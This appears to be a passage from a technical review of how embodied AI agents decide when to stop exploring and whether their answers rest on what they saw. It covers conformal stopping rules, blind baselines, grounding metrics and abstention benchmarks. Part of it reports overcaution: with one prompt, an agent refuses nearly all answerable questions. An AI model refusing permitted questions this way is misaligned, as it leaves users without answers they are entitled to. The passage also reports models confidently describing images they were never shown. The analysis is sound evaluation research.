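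Their results are hard to reconcile with the normal model. Over 100 questions, searches averaged 28.9, 28.7 and 30.2 steps with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3. They attribute the similar lengths partly to the minimum number of steps that any robot needs to reach the target. But under the normal model, about one ordinary view in six exceeds a threshold of 1, so the agent should typically have stopped around step 16, whether or not it had reached the target. The threshold seems to affect the answers, which scored 47.75 with a threshold of 1 and 54.25 with a threshold of 3.

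### Ruling out answers with conformal prediction

Explore-EQA uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers with a known error rate. The method needs examples with known answers, and it works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

At step *t*, the VLM supplies a probability *f*ₜ(*y*) for each answer *y*. It also supplies a relevance score, Relₜ, which is the probability that it says "Yes" when asked whether it is confident about answering from the current view. The software combines them:

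ρₜ(*y*) = Relₜ × (*f*ₜ(*y*) − 1).

The resulting score lies between −Relₜ and 0. Ren and colleagues describe it as large when the view is relevant and the VLM gives the answer a high probability, but an irrelevant view also brings it close to 0, its maximum. The score is easier to read as evidence against an answer, because it becomes strongly negative only when the VLM rates the view as relevant and the answer as unlikely.

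For a whole episode, the software takes the lowest score that each answer receives:

ρ̄(*y*) = minₜ ρₜ(*y*).

This is the strongest evidence against *y* from any single view.

The experimenters next calibrate the cutoff for ρ. The robot explores *N* scenarios with known correct answers, and the software records κ = 1 − ρ̄(correct answer) for each one. A high κ means that the VLM came close to ruling out the correct answer at some point. The experimenters choose an error level ε, sort the values of κ from lowest to highest, and take the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the quantile *q̂*, where the brackets mean rounding up. The cutoff for ρ is 1 − *q̂*.

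With 300 calibration scenarios and ε = 0.5, *q̂* is the 151st value. If a new scenario comes from the same distribution as those 300, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no higher than *q̂* is at least 151/301, just over half. With ε = 0.1, *q̂* would be the 271st value, and at most 29 of the 300 correct answers would ever have fallen below the cutoff.

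In a new home, the robot can't wait for the end of the episode to find the minimum, but it doesn't need to. A minimum is at or above the cutoff exactly when every score is. At each step, the software can form the set

*C*ₜ = {*y* : ρₜ(*y*) ≥ 1 − *q̂*}

and keep only the answers that have been in every set so far. The robot stops when this intersection contains one answer. If several answers remain at the step limit, or if none remains, it returns to the view with the highest relevance score and gives the answer that the VLM favoured there.

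### A worked example

Suppose calibration gives a cutoff of −0.5. The robot first looks down a hallway, then into the kitchen.

| View | | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, relevance 0.1 | Probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | ρ | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Kitchen, relevance 0.9 | Probability | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | ρ | −0.765 | −0.18 | −0.873 | −0.882 |

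In the hallway, the VLM strongly favours A, but all four answers score above −0.5, so all four remain. In the kitchen, only B remains, so the robot stops and answers B. The owner can learn from the log that the hallway view had no effect on the stop and that the kitchen view eliminated A, C and D.

A view can eliminate an answer here only if its relevance is above 0.5, because Rel × (1 − *f*) must be greater than 0.5 and 1 − *f* is never more than 1. Ren and colleagues pad yes-or-no questions to four options with fillers such as "(Do not choose this option)". Even these fillers would stay in the set until the robot found a view with relevance above 0.5.

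The search could take a long time. Ren and colleagues looked at episodes in which the most relevant view led to the correct answer, and in most of them that view's relevance was below 0.5. With a cutoff of −0.5, the robot would have searched until the step limit in those episodes. A cutoff closer to zero lets the robot use less relevant views to eliminate answers, but it corresponds to a larger ε.

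Sometimes only a combination of views explains why the robot stopped. Suppose one view has relevance 0.6 and gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. It eliminates C and D. A later view with relevance 0.7 and probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10 eliminates A and D. Either view alone would leave two answers, but together they leave only B. A person who inspected only the final image would see that the VLM gave B a probability of 0.45, and might wonder why the robot had stopped.

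Elimination is also permanent, so if the VLM misreads one relevant view and eliminates the right answer, a better view can't restore it. A relevant but ambiguous view can even eliminate every answer. With relevance 0.9, an answer needs a probability of about 0.44 to stay in the set, so probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 would leave the set empty. The robot would then use its fallback and still give an answer. Whether it should abstain instead is a separate problem, and *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that current agents fail to recognise ambiguous questions.

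### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that, on average, the correct answer stays in the set in at least a fraction 1 − ε of scenarios. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) points out that such averages are taken over possible calibration sets as well as test environments. The rate for one fixed calibration set may be somewhat lower. With 300 scenarios and ε = 0.5, the standard formula gives a rate between roughly 45 and 56 per cent for 19 out of 20 calibration sets.

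The guarantee is weaker for an individual stop. Ren and colleagues write that the robot halts "with 1 − ε confidence that the corresponding answer is correct", which is stronger than what they prove. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot faces 100 scenarios. The rule might eliminate the correct answer in ten of them. If the robot narrows the set to one answer and stops in only 50 scenarios, all ten errors could fall among those 50, and a fifth of those stops would be wrong.

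The guarantee doesn't cover the fallback answers either. In simulation, robots that used all their steps answered only about 60 per cent of questions correctly, largely because the VLM misread views that did contain the relevant object. A stricter ε can't fix that, because it would tend to leave more answers in the set at the step limit, and the robot would then have to guess.

Calibration and test scenarios must also come from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues randomly split their questions into 300 for calibration and 200 for testing. The questions cover only 267 scenes, so questions about the same building could end up in both sets. The random split satisfies the condition, but it doesn't show how well the cutoff would work in a different kind of building.

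The distribution also depends on the planner, because the calibration images come from the robot's exploration. If an engineer replaced Explore-EQA's weighted draw with Prune-Then-Plan, the robot would take different sequences of images, and the old cutoff would lose its guarantee even if the homes, questions and VLM stayed the same. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the same problem in teams of robots, where new control policies can change the distribution of future scores. Chen and colleagues use conformal sets to choose moves in CPNav, and their guarantee that the correct move is never pruned depends on a similar condition.

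*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which concerns when to stop a mathematical solver, proves that a shift weakens the guarantee by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is 0.2, a 90 per cent guarantee falls to 70 per cent at worst. Someone installing a robot in a new home has no easy way to measure this distance.

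*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that an average guarantee is the natural one for deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population. A company can use such a guarantee directly to choose a stopping rule for ten thousand robots, but it is less useful to an owner who wants to know whether a particular robot had good reason to stop in front of a particular stove.

### How the conformal rule compares with simpler ones

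Ren and colleagues compared their conformal rule with two alternatives that used the same VLM and planner. The first stops when the entropy of the answer probabilities is low, meaning that the VLM puts most of its probability on one answer. This worked badly because the VLM often gave confident answers while the robot was facing something like an empty wall. The second stops when the relevance score passes a threshold. This helped the robot ignore irrelevant views, but the robot tended to search for too long. To reach 58 per cent success, the relevance rule used about 85 per cent of the allowed steps and the conformal rule about 71 per cent.

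They also ran six trials on a real robot with ε set to 0.5. The caption to their simulation results describes a larger ε as more confident, which reverses the definition in the text, but the two readings agree at 0.5. The robot answered correctly in four trials with the conformal rule and in four with the relevance rule, and the conformal rule took fewer steps in two trials. In one trial, the entropy rule stopped the robot after a single step with the wrong answer. Six trials are too few to establish a difference in success, and at an error level of 0.5 the right answer is guaranteed to be in the set only about half the time.

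In the two failures of the conformal rule, the robot had good evidence in view when it stopped, but the VLM answered incorrectly. In one, the robot had seen the relevant monitor under a board. In the other, its view included elevators with a sign showing the floor number. A longer search might not have helped.

Good average calibration also has limits for agents that learn when to stop. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) describes a route-following agent with a trained component that estimates a stop probability. The component's calibration error is 0.076, so predicted and observed rates differ by less than 8 percentage points on average. Yet in 34.0 per cent of episodes, the agent never makes a decision within 3 metres of the goal. An oracle stop would raise success in one run from 53.6 to 72.5 per cent.

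### Checks outside the model

More capable models still sometimes stop in the wrong place. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) tested one of the strongest current models on route following. In one episode, the model reported a fire extinguisher beside a doorway and stopped 12.3 metres from the goal, although it had earlier come within the success radius. It succeeded at the same task in two other runs. The model may well have been right about the extinguisher, but a landmark like that isn't enough to show that the robot is at the right doorway.

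Several 2026 systems treat the model's stop signal as a request or as one piece of evidence, and leave the decision to other software. *C²Nav* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) never asks its VLM whether the robot has arrived. Once the robot is on the last part of its route, the software keeps three codes, each set to −1 for evidence against stopping, 0 for undecided or +1 for evidence in favour. The first code records whether the current view fits the final instruction, and the second whether the journey so far fits the destination. If the evidence is still ambiguous, the software retrieves an image from a fixed distance back along the path and asks the VLM whether that place or the current one better matches the destination. It can swap the order of the images and ask again, and if the replies disagree, it leaves the question undecided.

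A fixed set of rules, which Zheng and colleagues call an evidence ladder, turns the codes into a decision to hold, inspect further or stop. Implausible depth readings, too little progress along the route or signs of a collision can prevent the stop. The software can also mark a rejected stopping place, so that the robot can walk back there if later views suggest it has gone too far.

Comparing places is useful because a yes-or-no judgement depends on how readily the VLM says "yes". In Zheng and colleagues' statistical model, *d*′ measures how well the VLM can tell the right place from a wrong one, and *c* is the amount of evidence it requires before saying "yes". It recognises the right place with probability Φ(*d*′ − *c*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *d*′ = 1, this is 84 per cent when *c* = 0 but only 31 per cent when *c* = 1.5. When the VLM compares the right place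 with a wrong one, it chooses correctly with probability Φ(*d*′/√2). For *d*′ = 1, this is 76 per cent whatever the value of *c*, but if both places are wrong, the VLM will still choose a wrong one.

On 100 route-following episodes with an 8-billion-parameter VLM, C²Nav succeeded in 31 per cent. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a direct question about arrival, success fell to 21 per cent, which is decent evidence that the form of the question matters. The evidence for the arrival module as a whole is weaker, because success was still 29 per cent without it. Removing only the walk-back step reduced success more, to 26 per cent, so the parts may interact, or a few episodes may have gone differently by chance.

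For someone reading a C²Nav log, the codes show which comparisons favoured stopping, though they don't show why the VLM preferred one image to another. Chen, Che and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessVLN*, give the observer physical measurements too. Their software issues a stop only if three checks pass:

stop = semantic check AND geometric check AND progress check.

In object search, the VLM must identify the target and draw a box around it before the agent can stop. The software then takes a fresh depth reading from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the box. The median depth must be at most 2.5 metres, and the reading counts as reliable only if its standard deviation is at most 0.5 metres. If the reading is missing or unreliable, the software instead checks whether the robot is within 1 metre of the navigation target on its map.

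In one search for a picture, the agent asked to stop at step 216. It was 0.40 metres from its target on the map, so it would have passed the fallback test, but the software rejected the request because the depth reading was 4.65 metres. The agent kept searching, passed the depth test at step 429 with a reading of 1.53 metres, and succeeded. The log is enough to fully explain the rejection but not to prove that stopping at step 216 would have failed, although the depth reading makes that likely.

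The fallback can also allow a bad stop. In a route-following episode, the robot had to go downstairs and enter the room on the left. At step 474 of a possible 500, it came within 0.998 metres of its target on the map, just inside the limit, and the software let it stop 6.48 metres from the true goal. The agent had selected the wrong target, so the robot's distance from that target couldn't reveal the mistake.

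Even a fresh depth reading can differ from the distance the benchmark uses. The sensor measures a straight line to whatever is in the box, while the benchmark measures the walking distance to the goal. In another search for a picture, the robot passed the depth test with a reading of 1.20 metres, but the episode counted as a failure because the walking distance was 2.15 metres and the benchmark's limit is 1 metre. One could still correctly say that the robot stopped because something it had identified as a picture was 1.20 metres away.

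These are selected cases, and the overall benefit of the stop checks is uncertain. With the checks added, HarnessVLN succeeded in two more episodes in each of two sets of 100. *Reliability-Aware Sparse Route Memory for Round-Trip Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reports a rise from 70.5 to 86.0 per cent when a checker has perfect spatial information, but the paired difference wasn't statistically significant.

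An observer also needs to know when a check ran, because only a check before the stop can keep the robot moving. In *NavHarness* (2026), the software captures four views at the proposed stopping place. A check before the stop can use them to withhold STOP and return the evidence to the agent. A second check, after the stop, only determines what status the software saves in memory. Either check can leave a favourable verdict in the log.

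Strict checks can also prevent an agent from stopping where it should. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) combined the model's judgement of arrival with checks in the surrounding software over 50 episodes. The software accepted a stop in 21 episodes, and 18 of those succeeded. The other 29 ended when the robot ran out of actions, but eight of them also counted as successes because the robot happened to be close enough to the goal. In one of those eight, the robot was 0.68 metres from the goal, and the model's last decision was to keep going forward.

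## Whether the answer rests on what the agent saw

The stove robot could correctly answer that the stove is off without using what it saw, because most stoves are off. Researchers can estimate how common such answers are by removing the images and counting how many answers are still correct.

### Answering without looking

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on EQAv1, an early EQA dataset with template questions such as "What color is the car?" Its nearest-neighbour method never enters the house. It finds the same question in the training data, or the one with the most words in common if there is no exact match, and returns the most frequent answer to that question. This scored 48.45 per cent, compared with 17.15 per cent for giving the dataset's most common answer to every question. The method did well by using the usual answer to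 each question, which it could do because all but six of the 933 test questions also appear in the training data.

The best navigating agent of the time scored 53.58 per cent when it started ten steps from the object, but only 44.32 per cent from 50 steps away. From that distance, it would have done better to ignore the house. Even models that received the last five views of an ideal route scored only about 56 per cent. (Views like these are an oracle, meaning a correct component that the experimenter supplies.)

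*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) concluded that answer accuracy is not a sufficient measure. It proposed also reporting how much closer the agent gets to the object, because an agent without visual input does no better than chance on that measure. This detects an agent that guesses without approaching the object, but not one that walks up to a car and then names the usual colour without using what it sees.

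Current VLMs can also keep much of their accuracy on a visual benchmark without seeing its images, even if they haven't been trained on its questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks and left out the images without telling the models. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average. In their written reasoning, they described details of the missing images, and this reasoning looked no different from their reasoning about real ones. A sentence like "the knobs all point up" is therefore weak evidence that the model saw the knobs.

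*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests how training could produce this. A model that ignores images can at best learn how often each answer goes with each question. Under the usual training loss, what it gives up is the information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known:

I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If 95 per cent of stoves in the training data are off, there are only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty for the image to remove, compared with 1 bit if half of them are on. The model has little to gain from looking, and since the training data never leave an image out, it doesn't learn what to do without one. In the paper's ten domains, at least one of five models answered 46.1 per cent of questions correctly without the image. That figure is higher than any single model's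 score need be, and the benefit of seeing the image varied from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points between domains.

### Answering Without Arriving

*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent that explores. In simulated houses, software plans a reference route to a target object through one, two, three, or at least four rooms. For every frame along the route, the simulator records the room and the objects in view. Templates generate multiple-choice questions from up to six of these frames, and each question comes with the numbers of the frames that are supposed to support its answer. The test set has 200 episodes and 800 questions.

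The agent has to find the target and then answer questions about other things along the reference route, such as which room held the kettle. If it takes a different route, it may never see the kettle. Garg and colleagues keep such questions because they want to score the whole system, including its choice of route.

They then vary what one VLM, with 4 billion parameters, receives before it answers. Guessing at random would score 33.0 per cent.

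| Condition | What the model receives besides the answer options | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | Nothing | 39.0% |
| Blind | Question, name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Closed loop | Question, a sample of images from its own exploration | 45.5% |
| Frame oracle | Question, stored frames that the question cites | 58.5% |
| Oracle replay | Question, the cited frames from a replay of the reference route | 57.4% |

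The closed-loop agent chose a valid action at every step but never reached a target in 200 episodes. It travelled 1.03 metres on average. Two features of the experiment made the task harder. The agent saw only the current image when choosing an action, with no history, and the software ended an episode after eight steps without a change of position, even if the agent was turning to look around. This rule ended 172 episodes. A larger model with a memory would probably get further. But a reader could not tell from the answer score alone that the agent had barely left its starting point.

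A second agent used MomaGraph-R1, a model that builds a graph of the objects in view before it acts. It also reached no targets. Because it answered only after declaring that it had finished, it gave usable answers to just 128 questions, 54 of them correct. Two trivial policies, one that stopped immediately and one that acted at random, also reached no targets and could not answer questions.

A correct answer may be weak evidence of what the agent saw. In one pair of logs from a pilot run, the model was asked whether a toilet was visible in the kitchen, and it correctly answered "No" both times. The robot took eight actions and moved 0.00 metres in the closed loop, but travelled 10.75 metres and reached the target in the replay.

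### The shortcuts in each family of questions

The scores for the eight families of questions show that the robot's images made a difference, even though the blind and closed-loop conditions nearly tied overall.

| Family | Questions | Options only | Blind | Closed loop | Oracle replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence across rooms | 131 | 51.9% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| Global count | 120 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
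| Rooms visited | 116 | 32.8% | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Existence | 113 | 31.0% | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Presence change | 102 | 49.0% | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Room identification | 80 | 28.7% | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Order of first sight | 73 | 60.3% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Counting | 65 | 24.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

The closed-loop agent answered 42 more questions correctly than the blind agent in four question families and 41 fewer in three others. The inputs clearly affected the answers, even though the totals differ by only one. The images may not explain the whole effect, because only the blind prompt names the target's room.

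The room name could matter a great deal for room identification. With the name and no images, the model scored 65.0 per cent, about the same as with the replayed frames. Ordinary expectations about where objects belong might also produce that score, and Garg and colleagues suggest testing this by shuffling the room names or putting objects in unusual rooms. They also consider the persistence, existence and order questions vulnerable to guessing from text. On order questions, the model scored 60.3 per cent from the answer options alone. Chance is 50 per cent if every order question offers only "before" and "after", as their example does, and with 73 questions some of the difference may be luck.

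The presence-change family has a different fault, in that a model could answer wrongly because it used the cited frames properly. One question asks whether a bed was visible at some point and later out of view. The bed appears in frames 0 and 1 and is out of view from frame 2 onwards, so the correct answer is "Yes". But the question cites only frames 0 and 1, and a model that examined them carefully would have good reason to answer "No". This may be why the model did worse with the cited frames than with images from its own failed exploration.

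On the questions about rooms visited, the model could score well by counting its images. The number of cited frames equals the number of rooms in 69 of the 116 questions, so always answering with the frame count would score 59.5 per cent, whatever the images showed. The replay score is higher, at 68.1 per cent, but the difference doesn't measure how much the model used what it saw, because it could have combined the image count with other clues. Excluding these questions shrinks the gap between the closed loop and the replay from 11.9 to roughly 8 points.

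By contrast, even the reference frames don't help with global count. The model may fail to add up objects across images, or may miss some entirely, since an object needs to cover only about 33 pixels to be recorded. The question's wording also contributes, because it refers to the whole house while the official answer counts only objects that appear in the sampled frames.

Designers can remove the questions that a model answers correctly without visual input, but this can change the mix of questions and discard some that the model only guessed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) filters VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions, in this way. For one model, the filtering widened the gap between scores with and without visual input from 11.1 to 13.2 points, but it removed 85.7 per cent of one type of question and only 2.3 per cent of another. Asadi and colleagues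 drop any question that at least one of three models answers correctly without images, which removed 75 per cent of a benchmark with four options per question. This rule would still have removed 58 per cent if the three models had guessed independently at random, so a correct blind answer to a single question may just be luck.

### Scoring the evidence along with the answer

Jiang and colleagues leave the questions in and make the score depend on what the agent was looking at. Their benchmark, EXPRESS-Bench, uses a VLM as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the agent's answer and the agent's final image, and returns two scores. The first, σ, rates correctness from 1 to 5. The second, δ, rates grounding. It is 1 if the relevant object is in the image and the agent describes it accurately, 0.5 if the object is there but the description is wrong, and 0 if the answer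 has nothing to do with the image. The exploration-answer consistency over *N* questions is

*C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (σᵢ × δᵢ / 5) × 100%.

In one example, the owner asks whether the artwork on the living-room wall is colourful. The agent correctly says that it is, so σ is 5. But its final view is irrelevant to the question, so δ is 0 and the answer scores 0 per cent instead of 100.

Setting every δ to 1 gives *C*\*, a score that leaves out grounding. Fine-EQA falls from 63.95 on *C*\* to 40.55 on *C*, and the agent that wanders at random falls from 62.75 to 36.95. Three language models that received only the question scored between 57 and 59 on *C*\*, a few points below both agents.

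Part of the drop from *C*\* to *C* can come from wrong answers rather than lucky guesses. Because the lowest value of σ is 1, a completely wrong answer still scores 20 per cent on *C*\*, but it scores 0 on *C* if the view is irrelevant. An agent that faced a blank wall and got every question wrong would therefore drop from 20 per cent to 0.

The grounding score also depends on how accurately another model, the judge, interprets the image. The judge is given the correct answer, which might lead it to report an object that isn't there. The only image it receives is the final one, so a robot that saw the artwork, turned round and answered from memory would probably get a δ of 0. The scoring prompt also calls for a 0 when the object is missing from the image. Taken literally, this penalises a correct "no" to a question like "Is there a lamp on the table?"

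Even with a perfect judge, the metric would have a more basic problem, because an image can support an answer without having influenced it. Fine-EQA's answering prompt includes an example in which the model doesn't know whether a door is open and picks one state at random. If the robot happens to face an open door and the model picks "open", the answer gets full marks for correctness and grounding. The metric can identify answers that the final view doesn't support, but it can't show whether the model used a view that does.

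### When the agent should not answer

A prompt that encourages guessing also discourages the agent from admitting it has no evidence. Hong and colleagues instruct their agents in ESI-Bench not to answer until they have enough evidence, but there are some questions a robot cannot answer by looking. AbstainEQA, the benchmark in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tests whether models withhold an answer in such cases. In the paper's opening example, an elderly user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that has never been in the bathroom says it is dry.

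To find out how often people ask such questions, researchers showed 50 volunteers videos of homes and collected 500 questions from them, of which 32.4 per cent lacked the context needed for an answer. This is only a rough guide to what owners would ask, because the volunteers were asking about strangers' homes. The full benchmark pairs 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones and divides the unanswerable ones into five categories. The table gives recall, the share of unanswerable questions that were left unanswered, for a group of people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the main test.

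| Category | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability limitation | What is inside the box? (The robot can't open it.) | 60.90% | 98.74% |
| Referential underspecification | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.40% | 88.55% |
| Preference dependence | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.12% | 75.23% |
| Information unavailability | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.30% | 99.10% |
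| False presupposition | What material is the teddy bear on the bed? (There isn't one.) | 39.71% | 94.19% |
| All | | 42.79% | 91.17% |

The model did worst when the question could refer to several things. For example, when there were several white cabinets, it typically described one and did not mention the others. That answer may be grounded in an image but not be about the cabinet the owner meant.

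These models had received no instruction to consider abstaining. Adding one helps, but it can make a model refuse too much. A short prompt raised a 7-billion-parameter model's recall from 28.61 to 75.86 per cent but lowered its precision, the share of its refusals that were justified, from 76.85 to 56.84 per cent. Its overall accuracy at deciding whether to answer stayed close to 60 per cent. With a more detailed prompt, an agent built on Explore-EQA refused 99.46 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but its overall accuracy was 49.73 per cent, so it must have refused nearly all the answerable ones too.

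Larger models are better at handling the instruction to abstain when they lack evidence. In the supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, GPT-5 made the right decision on 79.25 per cent of questions when given this instruction, compared with 93.23 per cent for people. Human annotators checked the reasons that models gave for abstaining. GPT-5's reason matched the actual problem with the question in 82.71 per cent of its refusals, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 78.14 per cent and Claude 4.5's in 67.09 per cent. So a robot may be right to refuse but give its owner the wrong reason. For example, it may say that it can't see the cabinet when the actual problem is that the question could refer to any of three cabinets.

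Models trained to abstain can also say "I don't know" without relying on the images. After training on examples from the benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 86.53 per cent of test questions. A version trained on the text alone scored the same, and a simple classifier that weighs the words in the question scored 85.88 per cent. Words such as "who" were enough to suggest that a question was unanswerable. When asked about the brand of a monitor, the trained model said that it didn't know, both in a scene where the brand wasn't visible and in one where the HP logo was clearly visible.

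### Removing the cited image

To test an explanation for a particular answer, an investigator can put the same question to the same model under four conditions:

- with no images;
- with the images the robot collected;
- with reference images known to show the answer;
- with the robot's images minus the one that its explanation cites.

The investigator can take the robot's images from the episode log instead of running it again. This keeps the route fixed, so any change is in how the agent answers, not how it searches. Comparing the probabilities of the answers is also better than comparing the answers themselves, since even a large shift in probability may not change "off" to "on".

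Suppose the stove robot cites its image of the knobs. The probability it gives to "off" might follow any of these patterns:

| No images | Own images | Reference images | Cited image removed | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.62 | The cited image led to the answer |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | Other images were enough, or the cited one wasn't used |
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | The question alone was enough |
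| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.60 | The robot didn't collect the evidence |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | The model couldn't use good evidence |

If removing the cited image leaves the probability at 0.94, the investigator should also remove any other views of the stove. If the probability then drops to 0.60, the robot was relying on having seen the stove, but not on that particular image.

When the model is just as likely to answer "off" without any images, comparing the two answers can't show whether it used the images it was given. It might have examined the stove and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that, in general, the output alone can't show whether a model relied on an image, and treats agreement between the two answers only as a proxy. Substituting a picture of a lit stove would help, because a model that still answers "off" is not using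 what the image shows.

Garg and colleagues ran versions of the first three conditions but didn't remove individual cited images. Their results show what has to stay constant. If the blind prompt names a room, the other prompts should too. The number of images should also stay the same, so replacing the cited image with an uninformative one is safer than deleting it. The wording of the no-image prompt also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. Telling the model there are no images may therefore lead an investigator to underestimate how much it can do without them.

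Removing a whole image shows only that something in it mattered. To test whether the knobs mattered, the investigator has to edit them out without changing the rest of the kitchen, and the editing itself can affect the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measures this effect by running 500 images through the same editing software twice, once to remove an object and once with the instruction to change nothing. When the model answered before explaining, its answer changed in 9.4 per cent of cases after an object was removed and in 3.6 per cent after the edit that was supposed to change nothing. When the model reasoned first, the figures were 13.8 and 8.0 per cent. If removing the knobs from a picture of the stove changes the robot's answer, the investigator therefore also needs to test the picture with an edit meant to change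 nothing before concluding that the knobs mattered.

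## Finding which decision caused a failure

Suppose the stove robot answers "off" when the stove is on. It may have searched the wrong room, stopped before the knobs came into view, or misread a clear image of them. To find out which decision causes the most failures, researchers use oracle substitution. They replace one component with an oracle, keep the rest of the agent unchanged and rerun the same tasks. If a robot answers 50 per cent of questions correctly when it chooses its own views and 80 per cent when the experimenter chooses them, the robot's choice of views lowers its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

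Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, write this as a formula for agents that explore and then answer. Let *M* be the model that answers, and let *S* be its average score with the views from a given route. The loss from exploration is then

Δ = *S*(oracle route, *M*) − *S*(own route, *M*),

where the oracle route is the shortest one that brings every necessary object into view. Because *M* is the same in both terms, a difference between them must come from what *M* received. The replayed reference routes that Garg and colleagues used are another way of measuring the first term.

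### Giving the model the right views

Hong and colleagues used this method in ESI-Bench, published in May 2026. It has 3,081 tasks of 29 types in simulated rooms, and the agent has up to 30 steps to move, turn, pick things up or pour liquids. They tested models with four sets of views: a single view from the starting position, 30 views from a random trajectory, the views the model collected itself, and the views along a correct sequence of actions. GPT-4o proposed the correct sequences, and human annotators checked them. The table compares GPT-5's accuracy with people's, in per cent.

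| Type of question | One view | Random views | Own exploration | Right views | People, own exploration | People, right views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid containment | 45.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Physical contact | 40.0 | 41.7 | 64.2 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Material transparency | 30.3 | 36.7 | 66.1 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Geometric configuration | 25.3 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 86.3 |

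Rigid containment includes questions about how to fit several objects into several boxes. GPT-5 did no better on these after exploring than from the starting position, but with the right views it answered nearly all of them correctly. Scores for this type move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests there are only about 40 questions, but a 52.5-point gap is much too large to be luck.

Geometric configuration includes questions such as whether three cups form an equilateral triangle. The right views didn't help GPT-5 at all on these questions, although people could use them. Gemini 3.1 reached 44.6 per cent with the right views, and 100 per cent when it also received a description of the scene built from the simulator's exact 3D data. So Gemini's weak point seems to be working out the geometry from pictures.

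Hong and colleagues conclude that poor choice of action causes more failures than poor perception. That is a fair reading if "action" is understood broadly. The correct sequence shows the results of lifting or pouring something, and it ends once the evidence is complete. The 52.5 points therefore reflect the combined effect of decisions about where to look, what to handle and when to stop, and the experiment doesn't show how many points better stopping alone would recover.

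A separate test varied the maximum number of steps for Gemini 3.1 from 5 to 50. Accuracy rose quickly up to 15 or 20 steps, levelled off at around 30 and fell slightly beyond 40. Raising the limit evidently doesn't keep improving accuracy, but an agent that answers after six steps never uses the extra ones, so this test doesn't show what would happen if it had to keep looking.

### Committing too early

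The 28 people in the study had the same images, actions and step limit as the models. On several types of question, they were only slightly better than GPT-5 when both were given the right views, but much better when both had to explore. Hong and colleagues found in the trajectories that people sought views that could disprove their current guess, while models tended to answer early and with high confidence. In one example, a model had to decide whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It guessed a cupboard, then moved backward and to the left but never took a view that could have ruled a cupboard out. It then gave the wrong answer with more confidence than before.

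An appendix to the paper turns these observations into three measures, each a percentage of trajectories.

| Share of trajectories in which the agent | People | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| saw the scene from several distinct viewpoints | 71.8 | 43.5 | 39.2 |
| had at least one view that told rival answers apart or counted against its first guess | 62.7 | 31.5 | 28.7 |
| changed its predicted answer | 41.3 | 18.9 | 16.4 |

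Hong and colleagues take the last row as evidence that models cling to their first impressions. But an agent has little reason to change its answer if it never sees evidence against it. If all the changes occurred in trajectories with a view of the second kind, people changed their answer in 66 per cent of those trajectories, Gemini in 60 per cent and GPT-5 in 57 per cent. On that assumption, the models differ from people much more in how often they find contrary evidence than in how often they change their answer after finding it. The measure of changed answers is also somewhat uncertain, because the models' prompt asks for a reason and an action at each step, but not a current answer.

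*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), a study of language-model agents, calls a commitment premature only if the agent settles before gathering or using evidence that would change its path. A robot that can see the knobs from the kitchen door can therefore answer from there without being premature. Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent would have found, so an oracle is useful.

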